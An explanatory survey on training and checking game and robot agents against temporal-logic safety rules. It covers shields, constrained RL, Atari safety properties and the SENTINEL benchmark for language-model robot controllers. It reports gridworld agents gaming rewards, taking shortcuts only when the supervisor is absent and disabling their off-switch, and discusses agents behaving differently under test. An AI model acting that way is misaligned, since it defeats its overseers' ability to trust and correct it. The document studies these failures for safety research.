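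Discounting can also change which policy is best. Suppose the agent can identify the target carefully, which takes 60 steps and always works, or hastily, which takes 10 steps but scares the target away for good in 30% of cases. The careful method satisfies the U formula with probability 1 and the hasty one with probability 0.7. But with γ = 0.99, the careful method is worth 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55 and the hasty one 0.7 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.63, so the agent learns the hasty method. Raising γ to 0.995 reverses the order, but a designer who doesn't know these probabilities can't calculate how high γ has to be.

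Manganaris and colleagues keep the safety part of the formula out of the reward. For each monitor state, a program finds the transitions into states from which the agent can no longer satisfy the formula, and negates their conditions. In *waiting*, this gives ¬(fire ∧ ¬identified). In *released*, there are no such transitions, so no actions are restricted. A neural network learns to predict how badly the agent will do on these conditions at the worst future moment, and the agent picks the most rewarding action that the network predicts to be safe. This resembles a shield, but it uses a learned prediction instead of a model, so it doesn't guarantee safety during training.

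### What finite practice can guarantee

Even with a perfect reward, the agent has to learn from a limited number of attempts. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked for which formulas a learning algorithm can guarantee a good result. They used the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard, in which the designer chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must find a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the game's unknown probabilities.

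They proved that such an algorithm exists only if there is some number H such that the first H steps of every trace settle whether it satisfies the formula. F≤30 flag, "reach the flag within 30 steps", meets this condition. G ¬ally_hit doesn't, because after any number of steps without a hit, an ally may or may not be hit later. F flag and (¬fire) W identified don't meet it either, because after H steps the agent may not have reached the flag, or may have neither fired nor made an identification.

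The proof uses pairs of games that a learner can't tell apart in time. In a shooting version, the agent must fire one of two guns at every step, and one of them is faulty:

- Each shot from the good gun has probability p of ending the fight, after which nobody can get hurt.
- Each shot from the faulty gun has probability p of hitting a teammate.
- Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent has to fire again.

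The two games differ only in which gun is faulty. An agent that always uses the good gun satisfies G ¬ally_hit with probability 1, while one that always uses the faulty gun will eventually hit a teammate. For any policy, the probabilities of satisfying the formula in the two games add up to 1, so no policy can be nearly optimal in both.

A single shot that has an effect reveals which gun is which. But with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, none of N practice shots has any effect. The learner then has to guess, and in at least one of the two games it will be wrong at least half the time. To keep the probability of failure at or below δ, it needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

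N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 10%, this gives:

| p | Practice shots needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16 |
| 1% | 161 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 |
| 0.0001% | about 1.6 million |

For any number of shots the designer allows, some value of p makes that number too small. The result holds even if the learner can practise in any situation without having to play its way there. Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on a version of this game with p between 10% and 0.1%. As p decreased, the algorithms needed more samples to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time.

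The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every game, but learning may still succeed in a particular one. If only the agent's own shots can hit teammates and it is always able to hold fire, it can satisfy G ¬ally_hit_by_me with certainty, and without practice, by never shooting. The difficulty returns when the designer adds the requirement F flag and the agent has to shoot to reach the flag.

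### Ways around the theorem

The simplest way around the theorem is to fix a horizon. If every match ends within 1,000 steps, the rule becomes "no hit in the first 1,000 steps", which passes the test. In the game with two guns, a p of one in a million then no longer matters, because the faulty gun would hit a teammate in only about 0.1% of matches. If p is larger, the learner finds out sooner which gun is faulty. Most game experiments have a maximum episode length, so the theorem does not rule out a guarantee for them. But the learner may still need an enormous number of samples, since that number can grow with the horizon.

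A second reply is to use discounting. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that any computable, uniformly continuous objective can be learned. Uniform continuity roughly means that, for any tolerance, there is a step after which the rest of the run can't change the score by more than that amount. Discounted rewards and discounted reward machines have this property. With γ = 0.99, a friendly hit at step 500 changes the score by less than 1% of the penalty. The formula G ¬ally_hit lacks this property because a hit at any step changes the verdict from 1 to 0. The guarantee therefore covers a different goal from the original one, as with the agent that learned to identify targets hastily. Some methods approach the formula as their discount factors approach 1, but Yang and colleagues point out that how close to 1 the factors must be depends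 on the game's unknown probabilities.

A third option is to know something about the game in advance. If the designer knows that no possible event has a probability below 1%, then 161 shots are enough to find the faulty gun with δ = 10%. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues (2014) that gives a guarantee under this kind of assumption. They also describe a method by Ashok and colleagues (2019) that stops after a set time and returns a bound ε on how far its policy can be from optimal. In the worst case ε is 1, which gives no information.

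### Objectives and constraints

An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying a formula can still be dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives an example in which an agent should reach a target without ever entering an unsafe state. Option a is always safe and reaches the target half the time. Option b leads to an unsafe state 40% of the time, but the agent chooses it because it is more likely than option a to satisfy "safe and arrive".

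In the shooting game, the formula might be G ¬ally_hit_by_me ∧ F flag. Suppose the agent can either sneak to the flag or shoot its way there. Sneaking never harms anyone but gets the flag in only 50% of matches. Shooting gets the flag without hitting a teammate in 60% of matches and hits a teammate in the other 40%. The agent will choose to shoot because that plan satisfies the formula more often. Failing to get the flag and shooting a teammate count as equally bad under the formula, and further training won't change that.

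Wagner and colleagues propose separating the two parts. The agent maximises the probability of F flag, subject to G ¬ally_hit_by_me holding with a probability of at least, say, 90%. The best policy is then to shoot its way through in a quarter of matches and sneak in the rest, which gives a risk of hitting an ally of exactly 0.25 × 0.4 = 10%. They prove that an optimal policy for such a problem can always take this form, choosing randomly between two fixed policies at the start.

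The designer may not have wanted this either. If a match ends with the first friendly hit, the agent gets the flag in 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 60% = 52.5% of matches. It uses its whole 10% allowance to gain 2.5 percentage points over sneaking every time. A constraint only limits the risk, and an agent that maximises something else will take any permitted risk that brings even a tiny gain. With a threshold of 100%, it would always sneak.

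Their learning algorithm estimates the game's probabilities and then uses linear programming to find the best policy. As the data grow, the excess risk and the lost performance shrink to zero. But the theorem of Yang and colleagues applies too, so the algorithm can't guarantee how good its policy is after any fixed number of steps.

### Constraints for game characters and cars

Game developers had already tried constraints without temporal logic. In 2022, Ubisoft described characters that had learned to exploit their reward functions. One jumped constantly while navigating a map, and another, in the fighting game *For Honor*, ran away to ambush its opponent.

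The remedy, which *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out in full, is to use only costs that are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. After rescaling, the expected discounted total of such a cost is the probability that the character shows the behaviour at a given step. The designer can then set a limit, such as jumping at no more than 10% of steps. The training algorithm finds the penalty by a Lagrangian method, which raises the weight on a cost while the character exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

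A limit on the share of steps suits jumping better than friendly fire. A limit of 1% would allow an average of ten friendly hits in 1,000 steps. Adding the cost only when a monitor for G ¬hit moves to *broken* would fix this, since the monitor can make that move only once per match. Without discounting, a limit of 0.01 would then allow violations in at most 1% of matches.

Ubisoft tested the method in a small arena where a character had to reach a goal under up to five constraints. Without constraints, the character reached the goal but stepped in lava and ran out of energy. When an ordinary Lagrangian method was used to enforce all five, the character became so cautious that it never learned to reach the goal. Ubisoft solved this by adding a simple version of the task as another constraint, so that failing to reach the goal also counted as a violation. The character then learned to reach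 the goal while meeting all the constraints, and the same settings worked in a larger 3D world with rough terrain and buildings. The extra constraint has the same effect as adding F flag to a friendly-fire rule.

In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined a Lagrangian method with temporal formulas. Their method, PPO-LTL, runs an automaton for each rule, which outputs a penalty when the agent violates that rule. They tested it in the driving simulator CARLA, training each type of agent three times for 100,000 steps. The last two rows of the table show variants they tested to find out which parts of the method mattered.

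| Agent | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 1.3% |
| PPO with a shield | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 7.2% |
| PPO-LTL, strict cost limit | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, looser cost limit | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 23.6% |
| PPO-LTL without the collision rule | 0.159 ± 0.027 | 0.9% |
| Collision costs only, no temporal formulas, loose limit | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 26.9% |

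PPO-LTL reduced the collision rate by up to 45%, but this is weak evidence that temporal logic helped. The differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. Removing the rule against collisions hardly changed the collision rate, and a variant without any temporal formulas completed as much of the route as the best version of PPO-LTL. None of these agents completed more than about a quarter of its route.

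In a second environment, a robot had to cross coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until green". PPO-LTL agents hit the walls at a rate of 4.3% or 4.7%, depending on the settings, compared with 3.7% for plain PPO and 12% for PPO with a shield. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shield's poor result to the robot's continuous movement. Wall hits are weak evidence of whether the agents followed the temporal rules, which concerned the zones. The automata added only about 4% to the training time in this environment and less than 1% in CARLA.

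### Formulas in the loss of a sequence model

An agent can also learn from recordings of earlier play without playing during training. In this setting, some researchers use transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict a run piece by piece as a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Ansarifard and colleagues added an LTLf formula to the training of two such models, the Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer. Training minimises a loss, which measures how badly the network is doing:

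L = α · L_formula + (1 − α) · L_data

L_data is low if the network predicts the recorded runs well. L_formula is −log of the estimated probability that a run generated by the network satisfies the formula. To estimate this probability, the network generates several runs, and the formula's automaton, adapted to work with probabilities, reads them. Small changes to the network then lead to small changes in the estimate, so ordinary training methods can raise the estimated probability. Because the network generates these runs itself, the estimate may be wrong if the network has learned the game badly.

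The task was the earlier grid with bombs, and the results are averages over three training runs. The Decision Transformer changed its behaviour abruptly as α increased. With α up to 0.4, it always hit a bomb. With α = 0.6, it avoided every bomb but never reached the goal, even when the formula was G ¬bomb ∧ F goal, so testing only for bombs would have missed this failure. It avoided the bombs and reached the goal every time only with α = 0.8.

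The Trajectory Transformer improved much less. Training with G ¬bomb and α = 0.8 reduced the share of runs that hit a bomb from 64.7% to 47.0%. With the full formula, the best setting raised the share of runs that satisfied it from 1.8% to 4.7%, while bomb hits stayed at about 65%. Ansarifard and colleagues leave explaining the difference between the two models to future work. Including a formula in the loss does not ensure that the agent will satisfy it.

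### Formulas as tactics in StarCraft

The most successful of these experiments used formulas to teach agents how to win. *HYPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained teams for small battles in StarCraft II, in which each unit sees only its surroundings. Its HyperLTL formulas describe tactics, with one trace for each unit. For example, one encourages units to fire at the same enemies, and another encourages them to attack only when their weapons are ready.

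At each step, the reward is the robustness of the run so far, which gives agents feedback long before the battle ends. But the robustness of an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment, so after a bad mistake, being careful again doesn't improve the reward from that part of the formula.

On the StarCraft map "corridor", six units face 24 weaker ones. Teams trained with the learning method QMIX won up to about 60% of battles (the median over ten training runs) with a formula that encouraged them to defend a narrow passage. They won less than 5% with StarCraft's usual reward for damage, kills and victory. On a harder version of another map, with unreliable observations and random starting moves, teams trained with either of two methods won up to 25% of battles with a formula and none without one.

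Some of this advantage probably comes from the advice in the formulas rather than from the logic itself. The usual reward doesn't indicate that the passage is worth defending, so a hand-written bonus for standing there might also have helped. The experiments also mainly measured how often the teams won, not how often they satisfied their formulas.

Results on a map where one unit is a medic are better evidence that the logic itself matters. Changing the medic's quantifier from ∀ to ∃ means the medic needs only one suitable response to whatever the soldiers do. Since the medic can't see everything, a second network predicts the others' situation from the medic's observations. Teams trained on the ∃ version won more often with two of the learning methods, but the second network may account for part of the gain.

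The agents also followed faulty formulas. When Rafieioskouei and colleagues removed the part of the concentrated-fire formula that encouraged units to shoot, the teams won almost no battles. A different formula, for retreating from enemies, led to battles without casualties on their own side, as intended. The researchers call writing precise formulas the main challenge in using their method.

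## Checking agents against formulas in games

An agent trained on a formula may still violate it, and a shield protects only against what its model allows for, so the finished agent still needs testing. Games are convenient for this, and violations in them injure no one. A tester can save a match just before the agent fires and run it from there as often as needed. If the tester also fixes the random seed, the same actions always lead to the same run, so other people can reproduce a violation. The simulator stores the position of every player and bullet, and a labelling function can read them directly.

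Not every game offers all of this. Pommerman does not show who placed a bomb, and an online match against people never happens the same way twice. Games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, come close. The complete state of a game fits into 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers, and nothing random happens once the game has started.

### Forty-three rules for Atari agents

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 Atari games and checked seven trained agents against each. The agents came from five learning methods published between 2015 and 2018 (DQN, A3C, Rainbow, Ape-X and IQN), so the results are dated.

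Every property has the form G ¬unsafe. The properties differ in how the labelling function decides that a state is unsafe:

| Source of the label | Example | When the state counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | Do not die | The life counter drops |
| Score | Do not get knocked out in *Boxing* | The points lost add up to 100, the number of hits for a knockout |
| Pixels | Do not overheat the gun in *Assault* | Certain pixels on the screen show that the gun has overheated |

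The pixel labels took by far the most work and were the most prone to mistakes. But *Assault* needs a pixel label, because the agent loses a life both when its gun overheats and when an enemy shoots it, and the life counter doesn't show which happened.

Observed play can normally prove only that an agent breaks a rule of this form, but in this study it could also prove that an agent always obeys. The researchers started each agent from 30 different states, created by letting the game run for a different number of steps before the agent took over. After that, neither the game nor the agent did anything random, so one run from each state showed everything that could happen. An agent satisfied a property if all 30 runs were safe.

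The proof covers only those 30 starts. Researchers often make Atari games less predictable by repeating the agent's previous action with 25% probability at each frame. A five-minute game at 60 frames per second has 18,000 frames, so a single start could then lead to as many as 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ runs, far too many to check one by one.

Seven agents and 43 properties gave 301 combinations, and the agent satisfied the property in 72 of them (24%). There were 24 properties that every agent violated and only four that every agent satisfied. In most combinations, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. These figures do not fit the paper's conclusion that "most agents satisfy most of the safety properties most of the time".

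Some of the properties require nearly perfect play, so the low pass rate does not show that the agents were reckless. One property counts every throw in *Bowling* that isn't a strike as unsafe. Giacobbe and Kroening call their choice of properties highly subjective. The share of safe runs had a correlation of 0.69 with the score, so each accounts for about half of the variance in the other (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Part of this correlation arises because an agent that keeps dying has less time to score.

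The easy properties are more revealing. Giacobbe and Kroening call a property "shallow" if the agent could always have prevented a violation by acting differently at most ten frames earlier. In *Assault*, for example, the gun overheats if the agent fires too often in a short time, and a bar on the screen shows how hot it is. Every agent let the gun overheat, although an agent can prevent this just by not firing when the bar is almost full.

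Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) also published the study as a three-page extended abstract with the same title, but the two versions differ:

| | Full paper | Extended abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | 43 | 42 |
| Games | 31 in one place, 30 in another | 31 |
| Agents | 7 | 6 |
| Properties that every agent violated | 24 | 24 |
| Properties that every agent satisfied | 4 | 4 |
| Meaning of a "minimal" property | An agent must satisfy it to reach 10% of the human score | Agents that act at random satisfy it more than half the time |

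The main finding is the same in both. The difference in how they define "minimal" matters more, because the full paper argues that agents satisfy minimal properties as a side effect of learning to score, but under the other definition an agent can satisfy them without learning anything.

### Looking five steps ahead

Giacobbe and Kroening also built a shield. Shields usually need a model of the game, which nobody had for these games, so they used the emulator itself, the program that imitates the console. At each step, the shield works as follows:

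1. Save the state of the game and simulate the agent's own choices for the next five steps.
2. If nothing unsafe happens, let the agent act.
3. Otherwise, go back to the saved state and search for another sequence of five actions that is safe.
4. Execute the agent's favourite among the actions that begin such a sequence. If there is none, let the agent do what it wanted.

The researchers tested the shield on a DQN agent and an IQN agent. With the shield, both agents satisfied all the shallow properties in all 30 runs without further training. The shield also corrected violations of some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs.

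The shield did little for the other properties. The DQN agent had no safe runs for 26 of the 43 properties, with or without the shield, and the IQN agent had none for 21. In the version by Giacobbe and colleagues, the number of properties that no agent satisfied fell only from 24 to 22.

Looking further ahead quickly takes too much computation. An Atari player has up to 18 actions, so there are about 1.9 million sequences of five actions and 3.6 trillion sequences of ten. The shield rarely has to try them all, because it starts with the agent's own plan and most states are safe. But in *Bowling*, hundreds of frames pass between a bad throw and the ball missing the pins. A shield that looks five steps ahead detects the miss long after the ball has left the player's hand. To prevent the miss, it would have to search from before the throw until the ball reaches the pins, and there are about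 10³⁷⁶ sequences of 300 actions.

Shields built from a full model do not have this limit, but they must prepare for every move the model allows. The emulator shows what will actually happen. In the corridor with the side passage, if the game controls the teammate, a shield that can simulate the actual game would block only the shots that are going to hit. It could not do this with a human teammate, because the game does not determine a human's next move.

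The shield raised the agents' scores only slightly on average. Giacobbe and Kroening think this partly explains why ordinary training doesn't prevent the violations, since agents earn hardly any extra points by obeying the rules.

### Rewards with loopholes

The Atari agents broke rules that nobody had told them about. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) studies this problem in small worlds of at most 10 × 10 cells, each with two scoring functions. The agent sees the reward function and learns from it, but never sees the performance function, which measures what the designers want. If the two differ, an agent can get a perfect reward and still fail to do what the designers want.

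They trained two kinds of agent, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In four of the worlds, both learned to exploit the difference:

| World | What the reward counts | What the designers want | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Clockwise moves onto an arrow tile | Laps around the track | To move back and forth on one tile |
| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that are watered | To put a bucket over their head, which makes all tomatoes look watered |
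| Absent supervisor | Reaching the goal, minus 30 for a shortcut if the supervisor is there | No shortcut in either case | To take the shortcut when the supervisor is away |
| Side effects | Reaching the goal | Reaching it without pushing a box to where it gets stuck | To push the box into a corner |

In a fifth world, A2C also learned to press a button that disabled its off-switch, while Rainbow ignored the button. In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) call the results unsurprising because nobody had designed these agents to solve such problems.

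Temporal logic could close some of the loopholes, but it isn't easy. Suppose the arrow tiles in the boat race are t₁ to t₄ in clockwise order. A designer might write

G((t₁ ∧ X ¬t₁) → X(¬t₁ W t₂))

The formula forbids a boat that leaves tile 1 from returning to it before reaching tile 2. A boat that moves back and forth on tile 1 violates the formula, but one that goes round the track the wrong way satisfies it, because it passes tile 2 just before returning to tile 1. The designer therefore also has to forbid tiles 3 and 4 before tile 2, and write the same kind of formula for the other tiles. Even then, a boat that never moves satisfies all these formulas vacuously, so the specification also needs a clause that requires a lap.

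The other three worlds cause different difficulties:

- In the tomato world, the formula "always keep the tomatoes watered" is fine, but it fails if the labelling function uses the agent's own view. The labels have to come from the simulator.
- With the absent supervisor, "never take the shortcut" is an ordinary safety property. The more general requirement, to behave the same whether or not anyone is watching, compares two runs and needs a logic such as HyperLTL.
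- For the box, the requirement is that the agent could still move it back, even if it never does. LTL describes only the run that happened. Computation tree logic (CTL) can also refer to runs that might happen, using A for "on all paths" and E for "on some path". The formula EF box_home is true in a state if some sequence of moves from there brings the box back, and the designer can require it in every state that the agent visits.

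In each case, the designer has to think of the loophole before writing the formula. Leike and colleagues are looking for methods that also work where nobody has listed the loopholes, and they would not count tuning an agent to these particular worlds as progress. By that standard, writing a separate formula for each world does not solve the problem.

### Rules that change during a game

None of the Atari properties depends on what the agent has achieved earlier in the game. Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, tested such rules in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game *Doom*, where the agent sees only the screen. It must not touch lava before it has picked up a protective item, and it must not open the door to an enemy before it has both the item and a weapon. In LTL, this would be

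((¬lava) W item) ∧ ((¬door) W item) ∧ ((¬door) W weapon)

Each part has the same form as "hold fire until the target is identified". Omi and colleagues wrote the automata by hand and penalised the agent when it broke a rule. They also introduced the rules gradually. In a second game, modelled on *Minecraft*, the agent first learned never to touch lava, and only later that it could cross lava after taking wood to a workbench.

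Over ten training runs in ViZDoom, this agent earned about as much reward as one trained without the rules, and it had the fewest violations of all the methods tested. In the *Minecraft* game, an agent given only the final, most complicated rules earned less reward and broke the rules more often. Starting with rules that were too strict therefore helped, but the agents still broke some rules while learning.

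Omi and colleagues also state a theorem that any penalty works if it is lower than the game's reward. This is true if a safe policy exists and every safe step earns the same reward, but not in general. If a risky shot earns enough points, a small penalty won't deter the agent, even if the penalty recurs at every step after a hit.

### Using agents to check the game

Developers can also use formulas to test the game instead of the agent. They often change an object that appears in many levels, which can make one of those levels impossible without anyone noticing. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications for Regression Testing NPCs*, a 2023 conference paper, proposed that designers write in temporal logic how they expect people to play a level and then train an agent to play that way. If the agent later fails, something in the game has probably changed.

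Gutiérrez-Sánchez, Gómez-Martín and colleagues (2024), in *A Progress-Based Algorithm for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Regression Testing*, developed the idea in a stealth game made with Unity, a popular toolkit for building games. In one level, the player has to press two buttons in the right order and reach the exit alive:

F(button₁ ∧ XF(button₂ ∧ XF exit)) ∧ G alive

A program turns the formula into an automaton, and the agent earns reward for progress through it. If the task is to press two buttons and reach the exit, an agent that has pressed both buttons has completed two thirds of the task, and it earns a little more reward as it approaches the exit.

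To make the agent hurry, Gutiérrez-Sánchez and colleagues subtract a small amount from its reward at every step, which adds up to −1 if time runs out. An agent that can't find the first button could then lose less reward by dying early, so they recommend an extra penalty for breaking the rule that the agent must stay alive.

One experiment compared an agent trained on a temporal logic formula with one that imitated human players, in a level that tests navigation, using 25 runs for each version of the level. After a slight change to the obstacles, the agent trained on the formula still completed the level reliably, while the imitator did much worse and would have raised a false alarm. After a larger change blocked the path, both agents and a human tester failed. The automaton also showed which part of the task the formula-trained agent was stuck on.

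One successful run proves that players can still complete the level. Repeated failures may mean that the level is impossible, or only that the agent can't adapt to the change, so a person has to check the level.

### Household robots controlled by language models

More recent work applies temporal logic to agents that nobody trained on the game at all. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, tested language models as controllers of simulated household robots, and later added results for models from 2026. Typical rules are to keep liquids away from electronics and to turn the stove off eventually. SENTINEL checks three things:

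- whether the model can translate the rules from English into LTL
- whether its plan for a task obeys the rules
- whether the robot obeys them when it carries out the task in a simulator with physical detail

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans that are safe and reach the goal | Runs that reach the goal | Runs without a violation | Runs that do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 67.8% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
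| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 60.2% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 54.7% | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 55.3% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 58.0% | 30.7% | 15.2% |

All five models did much worse when the robot had to act. Zhan and colleagues attribute this largely to details that a plan leaves out, such as the exact position where the robot puts something down. But the plans and the runs came from different simulators with different tasks, so the drop may also reflect harder tasks.

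They also conclude that a model has to understand the rules before it can plan safely. This holds when the comparison includes small models that fail at everything. Among the five strong models in the table, translation accuracy is a poor guide to how safely the robot acts. DeepSeek-V3.1 translated the most rules correctly but completed only 15% of its runs safely, while GPT-5.5 translated fewer rules correctly and completed the most runs safely.

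In a comparison of four models, all had fewer violations when their instructions included the rules in LTL, but for three of them the share of runs that were both safe and successful fell. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 21.0% to 15.0%. Some of the added safety came from getting less done. The extreme case is Gemma-3-27B, a model that also receives images. On long tasks, it had by far the highest share of runs without a violation, 87.6%, but reached the goal in only 4.8% of them.

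One rule says that a lit candle must never come within half a metre of anything flammable. GPT-5 made 100 attempts at 20 tasks with candles, and none was both safe and successful. Its plans looked reasonable, but the program that moved the robot took the shortest path, past towels and toilet paper. The researchers added a simple shield that blew out the candle whenever a flammable object came into view. The shield helped when the towel was in front of the robot, but it failed in most of the tasks because the towel was often out of view and the shield ignored other rules, such as not bumping into open doors. It also would not work if someone wanted the candle for light.

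The formulas were much better at finding violations than a language model acting as judge. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 95% of the safe runs but missed about 83% of the unsafe ones, either by calling them safe or by pointing to the wrong part of the run. Zhan and colleagues then let a robot's controller revise its behaviour up to three times. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points with feedback from the formulas and by 5.2 with feedback from the judge. This comparison favours the formulas somewhat, because the same formulas determined which runs counted as safe.

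The formulas need checking too. One sample task requires the robot to finish with the oven on, but the task's safety rules include G(oven_on → F oven_off), which means that whenever the oven is on, it must be off at some later point. No plan can satisfy both requirements if they are evaluated over a run that ends when the robot reaches the goal.

In SENTINEL, Zhan and colleagues merge five runs of each task into a tree and check it with CTL. For a rule of the form "on all paths, always", this gives the same answer as checking each run with LTL, but checking 100 runs took 0.8 seconds instead of 18. The tree contains only the runs that happened, and the researchers say that SENTINEL detects violations but does not guarantee safety. With only five runs, a robot that breaks a rule in 20% of its runs has a 33% chance of passing them all (0.8⁵).

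### What carries over from a game

We learn more from an agent's failure in a game than from its success. The Atari agents show that an agent can become very good at a game without learning to obey a rule that requires no foresight, so a high score doesn't imply safe behaviour. Leike and colleagues regard their worlds as a minimal check because a method that fails there is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated setting. They add that a test suite can show that a problem exists but can't prove that there is none.

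Even when a simple agent fails, the result is weak evidence about whether a language model would fail. As Leike and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that has seen only a tomato grid cannot tell a bucket over its head from a clever new sprinkler. A language model has read about tomatoes and buckets, so it might avoid this loophole but find others.

An agent that succeeds in one game may fail in a slightly different version of it. In another gridworld, the agents learned to cross a bridge between two areas of lava. For the test, the designers moved the bridge by one cell. Reaching the goal is worth 50 points, but the agents scored −72.5 and −78.5 on average. Some walked straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. The formula G ¬lava was correct for both versions, but an agent that satisfied it in every training run could still violate it in the test.

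Outside games, a tester also loses the advantages that made the checks possible. The Atari shield depends on saving the game's state and trying out the next five steps, which a robot in a kitchen can't do. Cameras have to supply the labels, and no two runs are identical. Zhan and colleagues did test one plan on a real robot arm, which had to heat food in a microwave with a metal can inside. Their formulas had rejected the plan in the simulator, and it created the same hazard on the real table. They point out that this shows only that the simulator and the table share the same task description, not that safe behaviour transfers in general.

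An agent may also behave well because it is being tested. The gridworld agents had information about whether the supervisor was present, and took the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. Leike and colleagues compare this to diesel cars that ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test. Games are easy to recognise, and if a capable agent behaves differently in games than elsewhere, more runs and better formulas will not reveal the difference.

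### Proofs instead of tests

Some researchers conclude that testing can never be enough for the most powerful systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers should instead have to prove, or at least derive a reliable numerical limit on, how safe a system is. This takes three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
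- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system satisfies the specification in the world model

The corridor shield is a small example. Its world model lists the teammate's moves, its specification is G ¬hit, and its proof comes from computing the winning region.

They argue against relying on tests because testers can miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even long, successful tests support only modest conclusions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an accident, they suggest, its accident rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of passing the test, and the result can't be used to predict the rate once other drivers change how they behave around such cars. Theory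 can do better than testing. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. With ε = 0.1%, it falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them visible. They add that an AI could only carry out a complicated and dangerous plan if it could predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But people might not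 be able to check such a model, since it might exist only inside the AI.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection, that we cannot formally specify what we want of advanced AI. If he is right, even a perfect world model and a perfect verifier won't help, because there is no adequate specification to check the system against. Even the friendly-fire rule, "Never shoot a teammate", led to four formulas with different meanings, though it is short and the computer has the full state of the game. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

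Dalrymple and colleagues agree that specifications get harder to write as systems become more general, and that a substitute for "harm" may stop working once a system optimises for it. Their best reply is that a specification can be useful without covering everything people want. They describe a scale from 0, for no specification, to 7, for one that covers all human wishes in every context. A hand-written rule such as G ¬ally_hit_by_me is at level 3. In medical research, a rule could limit how dangerous a newly designed molecule may be without covering the rest of ethics. The Atari shield supports this reply in a small way, since it stopped the gun from overheating even though nobody had specified good play in general.

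Shah's side can reasonably answer that a limited rule prevents only the harm it names, and that a capable agent may reach the same result in another way. An agent forbidden to shoot its teammates can still block the door while the enemy shoots them. The designer can add a rule against that, but the list of rules has no obvious end, and each gap matters more as the agent gets better at finding them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that neural networks could learn concepts such as "harm" from examples and serve as propositions in the formula. The formula would then be precise, but whether an agent satisfied it would depend on a labelling function that nobody can fully check.

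The disagreement therefore depends on whether the worst outcomes can be listed briefly. They may be for a robot arm or a program that designs molecules, and a proof that covers only the listed outcomes is then worth having. For a general assistant with internet access, it is hard to see where the list would end, so Shah's objection is stronger.
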